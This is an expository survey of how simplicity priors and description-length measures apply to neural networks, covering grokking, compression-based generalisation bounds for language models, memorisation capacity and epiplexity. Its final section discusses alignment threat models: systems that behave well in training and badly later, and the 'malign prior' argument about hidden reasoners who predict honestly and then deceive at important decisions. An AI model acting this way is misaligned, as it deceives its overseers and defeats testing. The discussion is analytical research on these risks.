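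Sampling could measure the effect of a single exception only for very common functions, because ten billion draws can detect probabilities only down to about 2⁻³³. If exceptions lowered a function's probability as much as they do under the universal prior, the most common function would remain detectable with up to about four exceptions. Parity on 20 bits with the 50 exceptions is far too rare to detect this way.

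### Simplicity relative to an architecture

Language models show a similar bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues defined a small language whose expressions generate sequences of numbers, and measured a sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest expression. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave exponentially higher probability to sequences with short expressions, and the bias was stronger in larger versions. This could be because its training text contains many simple number sequences, but GPT models with random weights also gave higher probability to continuations that made the whole sequence simple.

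This measure avoids the approximations of Lempel–Ziv compression, but it depends on which operations the researchers included in their language. A network's architecture similarly influences which functions count as simple.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the ReLU function inside each unit with a curve made of about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop repeatedly trained new networks with the curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training inputs.

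For image classification, the new curves hardly improved on ReLU. When the same networks had to predict the class as a single number, the new curves clearly helped, and the better networks computed more complex functions. Across 16 tabular datasets, plain networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned curves closed the gap. In such data, a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, may change the output abruptly, and ReLU networks tend to smooth over these changes.

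The largest gains came on 22 arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks. A single curve learned on all of them gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned curve converged about ten times faster. The curves for modular addition looked like sine waves, which repeat at regular intervals as modular arithmetic does.

Teney and colleagues conclude that a bias towards simplicity can hurt, but they measure simplicity by smoothness. Modular addition isn't smooth, because its output jumps back to zero whenever the sum reaches the modulus, yet it has a very short program. The experiments therefore show that a ReLU network can assign a low prior probability to a function with a short program. They are not evidence against program size as a measure. Replacing ReLU with another activation function has much the same effect as choosing a different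 universal machine, except that no invariance theorem limits the difference for a fixed-size network.

Another experiment combined a handwritten digit with a photograph in each image, and either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, and their accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Curves trained for one half or the other shifted the networks' reliance towards it, but with enough training the networks still came to rely mainly on the digit. This experiment tested two competing rules, and none of these experiments measured how changing the curve affects individual exceptions.

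### Grokking and the critical dataset size

Modular addition also allows a direct comparison between a rule and a list of memorized answers. The task is to compute a + b modulo 113, so there are 12,769 possible questions. A network trained on some of them may soon answer all its training questions correctly and nearly all the others wrongly. If training continues long enough, accuracy on the unseen questions can rise to almost 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered this late jump and named it grokking.

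In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues explain the jump by the weight norm each mechanism needs. A network gives every possible answer a score. Raising the right answer's score lowers the training loss but usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. One mechanism is more efficient than another if it produces the same score with a smaller weight norm. The network memorises the answers first because that is faster to learn. As it slowly learns the rule, training strengthens this more efficient mechanism and weakens memorisation.

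A memorising network must store more with each new training example, while a network that has learned the rule needs no change. The rule should therefore become more efficient than memorising above some critical dataset size. The strength of weight decay shouldn't affect this critical size, because weight decay applies to both mechanisms.

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers that each contained only one mechanism. Networks trained on random labels had to memorise. Networks trained on large datasets learned the rule, which the researchers confirmed by checking that more than 95% of the size of the scores came from the sine and cosine functions the rule uses. To reach a given score, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm as the dataset grew. The weight norm of the networks that used the rule didn't depend on dataset size, although it varied considerably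 between runs.

The theory also predicted that a network could lose the rule after learning it. The researchers trained a network on every question until it made no errors, then continued training it on only a subset. When the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the remaining questions fell almost to zero. The change was abrupt and came at nearly the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both mechanisms. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, and one of these reached 83%.

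Those dataset sizes were slightly above the estimated critical size, so the rule began to win at somewhat fewer than 1,500 examples. Under the other measures, the rule wins with far fewer examples. An arbitrary label out of 113 takes 6.8 bits, so a 100-bit program for modular addition is shorter than a list of 15 labels. A circuit can do the addition with fewer than 200 gates, and Chashkin's formula suggests that a circuit for a list reaches that size at roughly 300 labels. These figures are rough, but they differ enough to show that the critical size depends strongly on the measure, although the rule wins under all three measures once there is enough data.

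The random-label networks come close to measuring how much each memorised case adds to the norm. But they memorise all their answers, whereas a network that has learned a rule with exceptions could use parts of the rule to store the exceptions, so the added norm could be quite different. Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, because grokking sometimes happens without it, usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may have an effect similar to that of weight decay.

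### Compressing a network as it learns

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured description length throughout training. Their tasks were addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. They trained on 20% or 30% of the questions and repeated each experiment with six random seeds.

A file compressor is of little use on the raw weights, because most of their digits are noise from the random start and from training. The researchers therefore simplified each weight matrix and rounded its entries first, keeping the change in training loss below a chosen tolerance. They searched for the combination of simplification and rounding that gave the smallest file after compression with bzip2. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods.

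In networks with weight decay or other regularisation, the compressed size rose as the network memorised its training data and fell as it began to generalise. Networks without regularisation never generalised, and their compressed size stayed large. The pattern appeared at every tolerance tested but depended on the compressor. Compressing the raw weights gave an almost constant size. Rounding alone did not show the rise and fall for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay.

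DeMoss and colleagues argue that the weight norm alone doesn't explain grokking, because a network with small weights can still store a lot of information in their precise values. Their regulariser adds noise to the weights during training, which destroys this information, and penalises weight matrices that can't be approximated by simpler ones. Networks trained with it compressed to smaller files than networks trained with weight decay alone.

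The compressed file can shrink because the network has learned a simpler function, or because it now represents the same function in a more compressible way. Test accuracy jumped at the same time, which supports the first explanation. Even the smallest files were too large for a useful generalisation guarantee. With about 2,550 examples, the bound the researchers used falls below an error rate of 100% only if the description is shorter than about 5,000 bits.

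The tolerance can also cause the method to miss exceptions. In the main experiments, the average loss could change by up to 1, measured with natural logarithms. Suppose a network had learned addition and 50 wrong labels among 2,550 examples. A compressed version that lost all 50 might have a loss of 20 on each, which would raise the average by only 0.39. The method could therefore discard the exceptions and measure only the size of the rule. With a much smaller tolerance, it would keep the exceptions but also more of the noise.

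### Penalising bits instead of large weights

The networks in these experiments learn the rule with help from penalties that only indirectly favour short descriptions. Such penalties can fail on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One example is the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network with a working counter handles these strings exactly, while one that only approximates a counter may fail on strings longer than those it was trained on.

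Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, studied a formal language for which a correct network is known. They found that this network is not an optimum of the usual training objectives, even with a penalty on the absolute or squared size of the weights. Stopping training early or randomly switching off units during training didn't make it one. The correct network became an optimum when they used the minimum description length objective, which adds the description lengths of the network and the data.

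Abudy, Well and colleagues (*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, 2025) extended the comparison to more languages and started training from perfect networks. Training with either of the usual penalties, or with none, moved the networks away from the perfect solution. With a description-length penalty, the search selected perfect solutions over approximate ones with every optimisation method they used.

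A norm penalty and a description-length penalty can rank weights in opposite orders. A weight of 100 has a larger square than 0.3718 but takes fewer digits to write. An exact counter may need large, simple weights, while many small adjustments may improve the fit to accidental features of a finite training set. A norm penalty can favour those adjustments, but a description-length penalty counts the digits needed to state them.

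These results show which solutions an objective retains, but training from random weights may not find them, as happened in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment. Like exceptions to a rule, the accidental features of a finite sample take a network extra bits to fit. But the formal-language experiments don't add known exceptions to a rule, so they can't show how many bits each exception takes or when the penalty would keep the network from fitting it.

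### When more data changes the solution

A two-part code predicts that a learner should change its solution as the dataset grows. Suppose predictor 1 takes L₁ bits to describe and loses D₁ bits per label compared with the best possible predictor, and a more complex predictor 2 takes L₂ bits and loses D₂. Predictor 2 gives the shorter total description once the number of examples exceeds

N = (L₂ − L₁)/(D₁ − D₂).

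If predictor 2 takes 4,800 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits per label, it becomes worthwhile after 12,000 examples.

The formula also applies to exceptions. For parity on 20 bits, a list of the 50 exceptions takes 786 bits. If inputs are drawn at random with replacement, a predictor that uses plain parity and assumes the correct error rate needs about 0.00075 extra bits per label. The list therefore saves bits overall only after about a million examples, roughly the number of possible inputs.

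*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) tested this prediction on images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, but its colour was also correlated with the label. A third clue was a small watermark in the rightmost column, drawn from a set of random patterns. To use it, the network had to memorise the patterns, which the researchers could make harder by adding more.

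They estimated how many bits it takes to describe each feature with a prequential code, which encodes each label using a model trained only on the labels already sent. They trained networks on data where only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on new labels until the network had learned the feature. A feature the network learns from a few examples therefore has a short description. They also shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured the drop in accuracy, to see which feature a network trained on the full data relied on.

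In one set of experiments, networks relied on colour when data were scarce and switched to shape as the dataset grew. In another, they switched from shape to a watermark. Making the colour less reliable caused the first switch to happen with less data, and the theory predicted that adding watermark patterns would make the second require more. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976. The networks changed more gradually than the theory predicts, probably because a real network can use two features at once, while each predictor in the theory uses only one.

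Switching to the watermark improves a network's predictions on images like those in the training set, but it can make them worse when the watermarks change. More data can thus move a network away from the rule that holds everywhere. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the amount of data could sometimes protect against this.

The high correlation doesn't support program size over circuit size, because the estimated description length of a feature measures how slowly networks learn it. The experiment therefore uses learning curves for separate features to predict which feature a network will use when several are present. A feature with a short program could still have a long estimated description length if the network learns it slowly.

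In these experiments, the watermark patterns come closest to a list of memorised cases whose length the researchers control. However, each pattern appears on many images, so memorising it helps with new examples, whereas memorising an exception that affects a single input helps only if that input comes up again. In this respect, the patterns are more like the rare but correct types in Feldman's theorem than like wrong labels.

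## Measurements on large trained models

Researchers can write out and compress the truth table of a network with seven binary inputs, because it has only 128 rows. A language model's table would need a row for every possible text, so researchers estimate a large model's size in bits from something else, such as the file that stores the weights, the training run that produced them, or the amount of random text the model can memorise. The results can differ enormously for the same model, partly because each method treats memorised cases differently.

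### The size of the weight file

The most direct method rounds each weight to a few bits (quantisation), compresses the file and counts its length L. Apart from a fixed program that runs the network, L is a description length for the function, so it can go into a version of the Occam bound that allows training errors. For n independent examples and a loss between 0 and Δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

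true loss ≤ training loss + Δ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A bound is vacuous if random guessing would satisfy it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for modern image classifiers. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first for language models, some with over 800 million parameters. The 2023 bounds counted each document as one example. A training set has relatively few documents, so the method had to compress the models until they wrote ungrammatical text.

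*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts every token (a word or piece of a word) as an example. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the proof uses an inequality that allows each item in a sequence to depend on earlier ones. The resulting bound is narrower because it limits the average loss on a freshly drawn next token only after contexts that already occur in the data.

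The largest models tested were versions of LLaMA2, Meta's family of open models, with two bits per weight. The dataset used with them had 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Bound on bits per token | Bound on next-token error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

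The bounds get worse as models get larger, although larger models predict text better. At two bits per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model's file is about 140 billion bits long, which adds about 20 percentage points to the bound on the error rate, compared with about 6 for the smallest model's file.

The same method can compare a network with a table of stored cases, such as a Markov chain, which predicts the next token from counts of what followed the last k tokens. The number of counts grows rapidly with k. Lotfi and colleagues found that the chain's best bound was 10.5 bits per token, at k = 1, and that the bound rose to 22.4 at k = 4. A small GPT-2 model that also saw only four tokens had a bound of 7.9.

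Memorised exceptions barely affect the size of a quantised file, because every weight takes up its two bits whether or not it is useful. But compression severe enough to damage the model can remove them. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some from short formulas and some random. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, accuracy fell much sooner on the random sequences than on the others. The memorised cases therefore move out of L and into the training loss, just as a two-part code can move them from L(H) to L(D|H).

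*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) studies models trained with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. The usual ratio is about 20, which gives roughly the lowest loss for a given amount of computing. Its bound adds approximately

C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C

to the training loss, where V is the number of different tokens, Σ reflects how much the loss varies between tokens, and C is about L ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens. At four bits per weight and 20 tokens per parameter, C is 0.14 for a model of any size. With 50,000 different tokens, the bound adds about 2 to the loss, measured in natural logarithms, plus the Σ term. It still improves with scale, because Σ falls and quantisation does less damage to larger models. But a file with a fixed number of bits per weight never gets smaller relative to the training data.

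### Describing the training run

The weights of a network follow from its training data, the random seed and the training program. A prequential code uses this fact to avoid sending any weights. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same inputs. The sender encodes each label with the current network, and both then train on it. The total length is

L_preq = Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, network trained on the first i − 1 examples).

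Philip Dawid introduced prequential analysis in 1984. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier showed in 2018 that prequential codes compress labels well when the predictor is a deep network. They argued that the full code must contain a description of the trained network, since the receiver ends up with both the labels and the network.

Suppose the network gives six successive labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, predicting each label before training on it. Encoding the labels with these probabilities takes 3.28 bits. If the final network gives each label a probability of 0.98, it could encode them in 0.17 bits. The difference of 3.11 bits is the regret, which, by Blier and Ollivier's argument, can be read as the size of the model.

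Wrong labels add to the regret only if the final network fits them. For example, 50 of 10,000 parity examples might have wrong labels, and the network might already have learned parity and assign each label a 0.5% chance of being wrong. Each wrong label then takes 7.6 bits to encode when it arrives, and all 10,000 labels together take 454 bits, which is also the leading term in the number of bits needed to specify which labels were flipped. If the final network has memorised the errors, it can encode the labels in almost no bits, so all 454 count as regret. A final network that still computes plain parity also needs 454 bits, so the labels add no regret.

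Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, turn the informal argument into a theorem. Let T(θ | x, y) be the probability that training on inputs x and labels y produces the weights θ, and let T(θ | x) be its average over the labels the data source could have produced. They define the description length of θ as

log₂ T(θ | x, y) − log₂ T(θ | x).

If training involves no randomness, this is −log₂ T(θ | x). By Bayes' rule, it also equals log₂ T(y | x, θ) − log₂ P(y | x), where T(y | x, θ) is the probability of the labels for someone who knows the weights, and P(y | x) is their true probability. The regret is similarly the log-probability that the final network assigns to the labels minus the log-probability that the prequential code assigns to them. So if the final network assigns the labels a probability of at least T(y | x, θ), the expected regret is at least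 the expected description length.

That condition can fail when a network underfits, or when it memorises so much that the weights nearly determine the labels. Suppose the final network gives each of 50,000 labels a probability of 0.999. Together the labels have a probability of about 2⁻⁷², so the condition requires the weights to leave at least 72 bits of uncertainty about them. Even complete memorisation could make the regret at most 72 bits too small, because no probability exceeds 1. More importantly, the theorem's code depends on how the training procedure behaves over all possible labels, which nobody can compute for a real network. The code's lengths are also not program sizes.

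Yang and colleagues measured the regret of 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers differed in depth, batch size, weight decay and other settings. Regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance. An earlier estimate of how much information the weights contain about the training set correlated at 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error rate. Regret also tracked the gap closely for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, except for three badly underfitted networks with negative regret.

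The high correlation is partly expected, because the regret is close to a generalisation gap summed over the course of training. Each block of labels is new to the network that encodes it, so the regret is the sum of losses on unseen examples minus the final training loss.

The paper's bound on test error doesn't add to this evidence. For deterministic training, the description given a prior weight must state which m of the m + n examples were used for training, so its weight is smaller than the probability of drawing that particular split. The bound allows any number of test errors that could arise from an unlucky split with probability at least equal to this weight, and this always includes errors on all n test examples.

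### Letting the model write its own training data

The regret can't serve as L in the generalisation bounds above, because no known code describes the model in that many bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the regret is a difference between two upper bounds. Suppose the shortest description of the data and model together takes 1,000 bits, and the shortest description of the data given the model takes 400, so the model accounts for 600. If practical codes take 1,100 and 700 bits, their difference is 400, which is 200 bits too low.

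The full prequential code is a valid description of the model, but it includes every random detail of the training data. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found that this code was longer than the uncompressed weights for models with 100 million parameters trained on two billion tokens. Their alternative leaves out most of the random detail by training a "student" model on text that it generates itself.

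At each step, the sender and receiver use a shared random seed to generate the same list of candidate batches from the student. The sender also has a teacher, usually a model trained on real data, and uses it to choose a batch so that the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution. Only the position of the batch in the list has to be sent. If Q is the teacher's distribution and P the student's, this takes about

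KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ (Q(x)/P(x))

bits on average. Suppose the student gives the two values of a binary token equal probability, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The token then adds 0.53 bits. Once the student has learned the teacher's probabilities, it adds nothing, whereas sending one particular token would still take 0.47 bits on average. Each batch also takes a few extra bits, which are negligible when the batch contains a million tokens.

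Encoding a model this way would take far too long, because the sender would have to try about 2^KL candidates per batch. Researchers can calculate the code length without encoding the model, by training the teacher and student together. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

Qiu and colleagues found that the code took one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than the prequential code. Larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code took about one bit per parameter. At that rate, the formula above adds about 0.64 to the loss instead of 2, again without the Σ term. The resulting bounds were tighter than those from an idealised four-bit quantisation that does no damage to the model, and they improved with scale because the bits per parameter kept falling.

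Memorisation also lengthens the code, whereas it would not change the size of a weight file. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the code grew, and the bound was best after about one pass.

An exception enters the code only if the teacher's samples include it. If a teacher had learned parity with all 50 exceptions and the student trained on 100,000 random inputs, those inputs would include only about five of the exceptions. The code describes the student, so it would leave out the other 45 or so. The code also never gets shorter when the student forgets something it learned earlier.

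### Memorised bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues measure memorisation itself. For a text x, a trained model θ̂ and a reference model θ, they define the memorised information as

K(x | θ) − K(x | θ, θ̂),

the number of bits by which the trained model shortens a description that can already use the reference. In practice, they replace program size with −log₂ of the probability a model gives the text. For the second term, they use whichever of the two models gives the higher probability.

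"How Much Do Language Models Memorize?" measured the capacity of small GPT-2-style transformers by training them on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, so each string contained 704 bits and had no pattern to learn. As the number of strings increased, the total amount memorised eventually stopped growing, and the paper took this maximum as the model's capacity. Capacity rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

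That figure comes from models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, trained for a million steps. With 16-bit weights, the architectures stored between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per parameter, with a mean of 3.51. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the mean only to 3.83. The figure is a lower estimate of capacity, since training may not find the best way to store the strings. In the same number of steps, one model stored about 18% less than its maximum on one of the two largest datasets and about 45% less on the other. Morris and colleagues note that an earlier study of stored facts estimated about two bits per parameter.

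At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 786-bit list of exceptions to parity would occupy about 218 parameters, or just over four per exception. This assumes that a network stores exceptions to a rule as efficiently as random strings, which the experiment didn't test.

On real text, a model can lower its loss by memorising or by learning general patterns, so the measured amount of memorisation depends on the reference model. Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on more data as the reference. As the training set grew, the amount memorised first rose, then fell when the smaller model began to learn patterns that the reference had already learned. Models trained on large datasets could complete training texts from their openings about as often as they could complete unseen texts. Reproducing a passage therefore does not prove that a model memorised it.

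The definition excludes information that the reference model also contains. If both models have memorised a famous poem, the poem adds almost nothing to the total. The estimates for text are also less certain than those for random strings, because the information in a random string is known exactly. For text, both terms are upper bounds, so their difference could be too high or too low.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the capacity figure also holds for larger models. Morris and colleagues used it in a formula for how reliably an attacker can tell whether a text was in the training set. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula predicted scores of 55, 75 and 95 at three dataset sizes, and the observed scores were 54.6, 71.1 and 95.9.

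### Looking for structure in the weights

Another group of methods looks for regular patterns in the weights. The coding theorem implies that strings with short programs are common outputs of random programs. Researchers have therefore run huge numbers of tiny Turing machines and counted how often each 4 × 4 block of bits appears as output. A block's estimated complexity is −log₂ of its frequency. The block decomposition method cuts a large matrix into such blocks and sums the complexities of the distinct blocks, plus log₂ of the number of times each one occurs.

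Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, applied this method to small networks with binary weights. On handwritten digits, the estimate fell along with the training loss. For networks with 3,872 parameters, its correlation with the loss was about 0.93, compared with about 0.77 for block entropy, a purely statistical measure. This advantage shrank in larger networks and almost disappeared with shuffled labels. The estimate's correlation was still about 0.68 in that case, so it tended to fall even when the networks were only memorising, and therefore can't be a simple count of memorised cases.

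The method fails on large matrices because there are only 65,536 different 4 × 4 blocks. A random binary matrix with 100 million entries contains each of them about 95 times. The method counts each different block once and ignores the order of the blocks, so its total is only a few million bits, although the matrix's program size is almost certainly about 100 million bits. The estimate is therefore not an upper bound on program size for large objects.

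Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, extend the method to ordinary weights. They round each weight to eight bits, put the leading bits of all the weights in one binary matrix, the second bits in another, and so on, then add up the complexity estimates for the matrices. In 100 pretrained image models with up to 100 million parameters, the leading bits were more regular than random bits, while the last bits looked random. In smaller experiments, the estimate rose when a network began to overfit, and during grokking it fell as the network began to generalise.

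These results show that training leaves patterns in the weights, but the number of bits is hard to interpret. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues warn that they may overestimate complexity by treating the eight matrices as independent. The limited number of possible blocks, however, lowers the estimate. By their formula, a single matrix of about five million weights would contain 99% of the possible blocks if all were equally common. Reordering a network's hidden units can also change the estimate without changing the function it computes.

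The learning coefficient measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weight settings shrinks as the permitted loss falls. In 2023 Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it near a trained network's weights. Their method randomly samples nearby settings, favouring those with low loss, and calculates how much higher their average loss is than the trained network's. The estimate is this difference multiplied by n/ln n, where n is the number of training examples.

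One memorised label has little influence on this search. If forgetting it raises the loss on that example by 10, the search favours parameters that encode the label over parameters that don't by a factor of only e^(10/ln n), or about three when n is 10,000. The result also depends on how the search is configured, and the search can move from the trained solution to a better one.

### Structure for a learner with limited time

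Finzi and colleagues measure the structure that a learner can extract from data in a limited time. Among all probabilistic models that run within T steps, they take the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

the length of the program plus the expected length of the data X given the program. The program's length is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy. The division resembles the one that Kolmogorov's structure function makes, but the time limit changes what counts as random. A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. The string has a short program, but for a learner with limited time almost all of it is entropy, and its epiplexity is close to zero.

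Finzi and colleagues illustrated the difference by training language models to predict the result of applying a simple rule 48 times to a row of 64 random bits. All the rules were equally short. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the output, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity was low. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, so epiplexity was high.

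Whether exceptions count as structure depends on the amount of data. In the parity example, listing the 50 exceptions shortens the total description only after about a million examples, so the exceptions count toward the entropy before that point and toward the epiplexity after it.

Nobody can search all programs that run within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues search over neural networks and measure their size with the prequential regret or the requential code. The regret is usually several times larger, but the two measures mostly rank datasets in the same order. With the requential code, Qiu and colleagues found more learnable structure in text than in images, and very little in random strings. Apart from sampling error, each search gives an upper bound on the smallest possible sum of the program's length and the expected length of the data encoded with it, but not on either term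 alone. A better search might find a longer program that predicts the data much more accurately, which would mean the first estimate of epiplexity was too low.

| Measurement | Object measured | What a memorised exception adds | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised weight file | Weights | Almost nothing, unless compression turns it into a training error | Grows with the number of parameters |
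| Prequential regret | Training run on particular labels | −log₂ of the label's probability on arrival, if the final network fits it | Is not a code for the model |
| Requential code | A student trained to imitate the model | Extra bits when the teacher's samples include it | Leaves out exceptions that were never sampled |
| Memorised bits | Information in the model about particular texts | Whatever the reference model can't supply | Depends on the reference |
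| Learning coefficient | Volume of low-loss weights nearby | Little, if it affects one training example | Depends on the settings of the search |
| Block decomposition | Small patterns in the weights | No fixed amount | Runs out of different blocks in large matrices |
| Epiplexity | Best time-limited model of the data | Its share of the list, once the list shortens the total | Estimates can be too high or too low |

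### Why a long description doesn't prove complexity

A long code for a model may only mean that nobody has found a shorter one. Finzi and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and other games by playing against itself, without any human games. Its weights take up megabytes, and a file compressor can't reduce them to almost nothing. But a program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could repeat the training and reproduce the weights, so their program size is small.

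For a model trained on text from the web, the corresponding program would have to contain the text, which usually takes more space than the weights. A shorter program may still exist, and Chaitin's theorem implies that nobody can prove the shortest one is longer than some constant, which Finzi and colleagues put at a few thousand bits on typical machines. Circuit size is computable, but even the 2026 lower bound for element distinctness, the first above linear for a function in NP, is only slightly more than linear in the number of input bits. Limiting how long programs can run doesn't solve the problem either. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues prove that some data sources of n bits have an epiplexity of at least order log n, but this is tiny compared with the estimates for real data, and the proof doesn't identify any such source.

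Random training data can give a lower bound on the program size of a model's weights. If a program can rebuild the training strings from the weights and a short correction, the weights must contain the rest of the information in the strings. The largest model in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities memorised about 25 million bits. If its training strings came from coin tosses, the program size of its weights is almost certainly at least about that large. But experimenters normally use a pseudorandom generator. The generator, its seed and the training script then form a short program for the same weights, so the lower bound no longer applies to program size.

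## Arguments about which measure should serve as a simplicity prior

Many algorithms can fit the same training data, and a simplicity prior is an assumption about which of them a learner is likely to find. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, use such priors to reason about failures that tests could miss, such as a system that behaves well throughout training and badly on some later occasion. Like parity with 50 exceptions, such a system follows a rule except in rare cases. If a description has to list those cases, each one adds bits or gates, so a simplicity prior gives the system a lower probability. If a short program can compute when to break the rule, the cases may add almost no bits, though they could still add many gates.

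### Reasoners inside short programs

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that the universal prior is "malign", because some of its short programs would contain intelligent beings with reasons to distort its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument using the task of predicting what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, or it could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and pick out the person's keystrokes. The second program may be shorter, because the universe's starting conditions could be simpler than the room's. The universal prior ignores running time, so it does not penalize the longer simulation. A program could also simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and report the keystrokes.

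Such a universe might take very few bits to describe. Programmers have written Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, in as little as six bytes. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could specify the game together with a starting pattern from which intelligent life eventually evolves and the cell to read as output. Allowing for error, Xu suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

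The inhabitants could discover the laws of their universe and realise that simple programs read their output from certain places, such as cells near the starting pattern. By controlling those cells, they could influence anyone in another universe who uses the universal prior. They would first predict that user's data correctly, since programs that predict badly lose their weight. When the user relied on the prior for an important decision, the inhabitants would change the prediction to suit their aims.

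This works only if the inhabitants' program has about as much weight as the honest programs that fit the same data. An honest simulation must contain instructions for finding the right person, which may be long. The inhabitants can work out which predictions matter and ignore the rest. Xu supposes that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that gives the inhabitants a large weight, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. By concentrating on these cases, the inhabitants multiply their program's weight by 10⁹ to 10¹², which is equivalent to shortening it by 30 to 40 bits.

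That margin is small, because reasonable universal machines can differ by hundreds of bits and nobody knows the length of either kind of program to within 40 bits. Xu points out that the argument needs only one suitable universe, but that universe still has to be simple compared with the honest alternatives.

The regret bound doesn't rule out such manipulation, because it limits only the total loss, which could all fall on the few predictions that matter most.

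Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly for a long time and then switches need not be longer than one that never switches. Storing the moment of the switch would make the program longer, since picking one moment out of a trillion takes 40 bits, but Xu replies that the program doesn't store it. The inhabitants decide when to deceive by the same reasoning that led them to predict well, so the exceptions add no bits.

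Other objections concern the inhabitants' motives. Simulating other universes would take resources they could use elsewhere, and groups with opposite aims might cancel each other out. Xu answers that one simulation effort could influence many universes, and that the simplest universe may have far more weight than its rivals. If everyone distrusted the universal prior, nobody would use it, so manipulating it would gain nothing. These replies depend on guesses about the preferences of beings nobody has observed, so they are much weaker than the mathematics of the prior.

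It's also unclear whether the prior would be wrong. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes its author's earlier view that if the universal prior gives a high probability to our being in a simulation, we should too, so nobody is being attacked. The author has since moved partly towards Christiano's position. A comment on the post suggests the problem may belong to decision theory, since someone could take the simulators seriously and still refuse to do what they want.

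### What a charge for time changes

Suppose the inhabitants' universe takes a trillion times as many steps as an honest simulation, because it has to run long enough for them to evolve and to simulate other worlds. Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so the extra steps add 40 bits. That would cancel the advantage in Xu's figures, but not a much larger one.

KT counts every step a program runs, which rules out both simulations. A trillion-bit file of ordinary predictive rules that answers within a trillion steps would have a far lower total than any program that simulates a universe. Counting every step therefore removes this threat by favouring long lists of facts over slow explanations.

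The threat may not require simulated beings, however. A review published with Xu's article argues that it extends to speed priors and neural networks. A system that looks for the simplest explanation of its own observations has to explain why it sees the world from one particular place. The hypothesis that someone is deliberately simulating that viewpoint may explain this in fewer bits than the laws of physics plus a location. A capable system could reach that hypothesis by reasoning about simulators in general, without simulating them in detail. The dangerous preference for short descriptions is here part of the system's own reasoning, so penalizing computation time during training would not necessarily remove it.

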